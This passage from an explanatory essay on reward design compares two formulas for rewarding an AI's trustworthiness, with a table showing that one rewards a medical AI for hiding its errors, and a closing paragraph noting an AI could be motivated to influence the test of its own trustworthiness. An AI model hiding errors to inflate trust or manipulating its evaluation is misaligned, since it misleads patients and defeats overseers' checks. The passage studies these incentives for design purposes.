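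At that level of trust, the reward is *W* + 1/(4λ). The second term is a constant, so the AI can increase its reward further only by becoming more trustworthy. Rewarding *W* directly would have created the same incentive without the excess trust.

She could therefore use W − λ(T − W)² instead. Here are the two rewards for a medical AI with trustworthiness of 0.6 and λ at 1:

| What the AI does | Trust | T − (T − W)² | W − (T − W)² |
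|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its errors | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Discloses its errors | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the version in the last column rewards the AI for being honest about its errors. Trust still matters in this version, because patients gain little from an excellent medical AI if they don't believe it, and a flawed one is dangerous when they don't know its flaws. But the AI is no longer a trust-maximiser, since it earns no reward for trust beyond what it deserves.

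Both versions require a measure of *W* that does not depend on what users think. If the designer asked users how trustworthy the AI was, people it had deceived would report high trust and also rate it as trustworthy, so the penalty would disappear. For an AI that reads X-rays, she could compare its answers with later diagnoses. Integrity and benevolence are much harder to check, and a request for personal advice may have no correct answer. An AI that could influence the test would also have a reason to do so, because its objective would now depend on the measured *W*.
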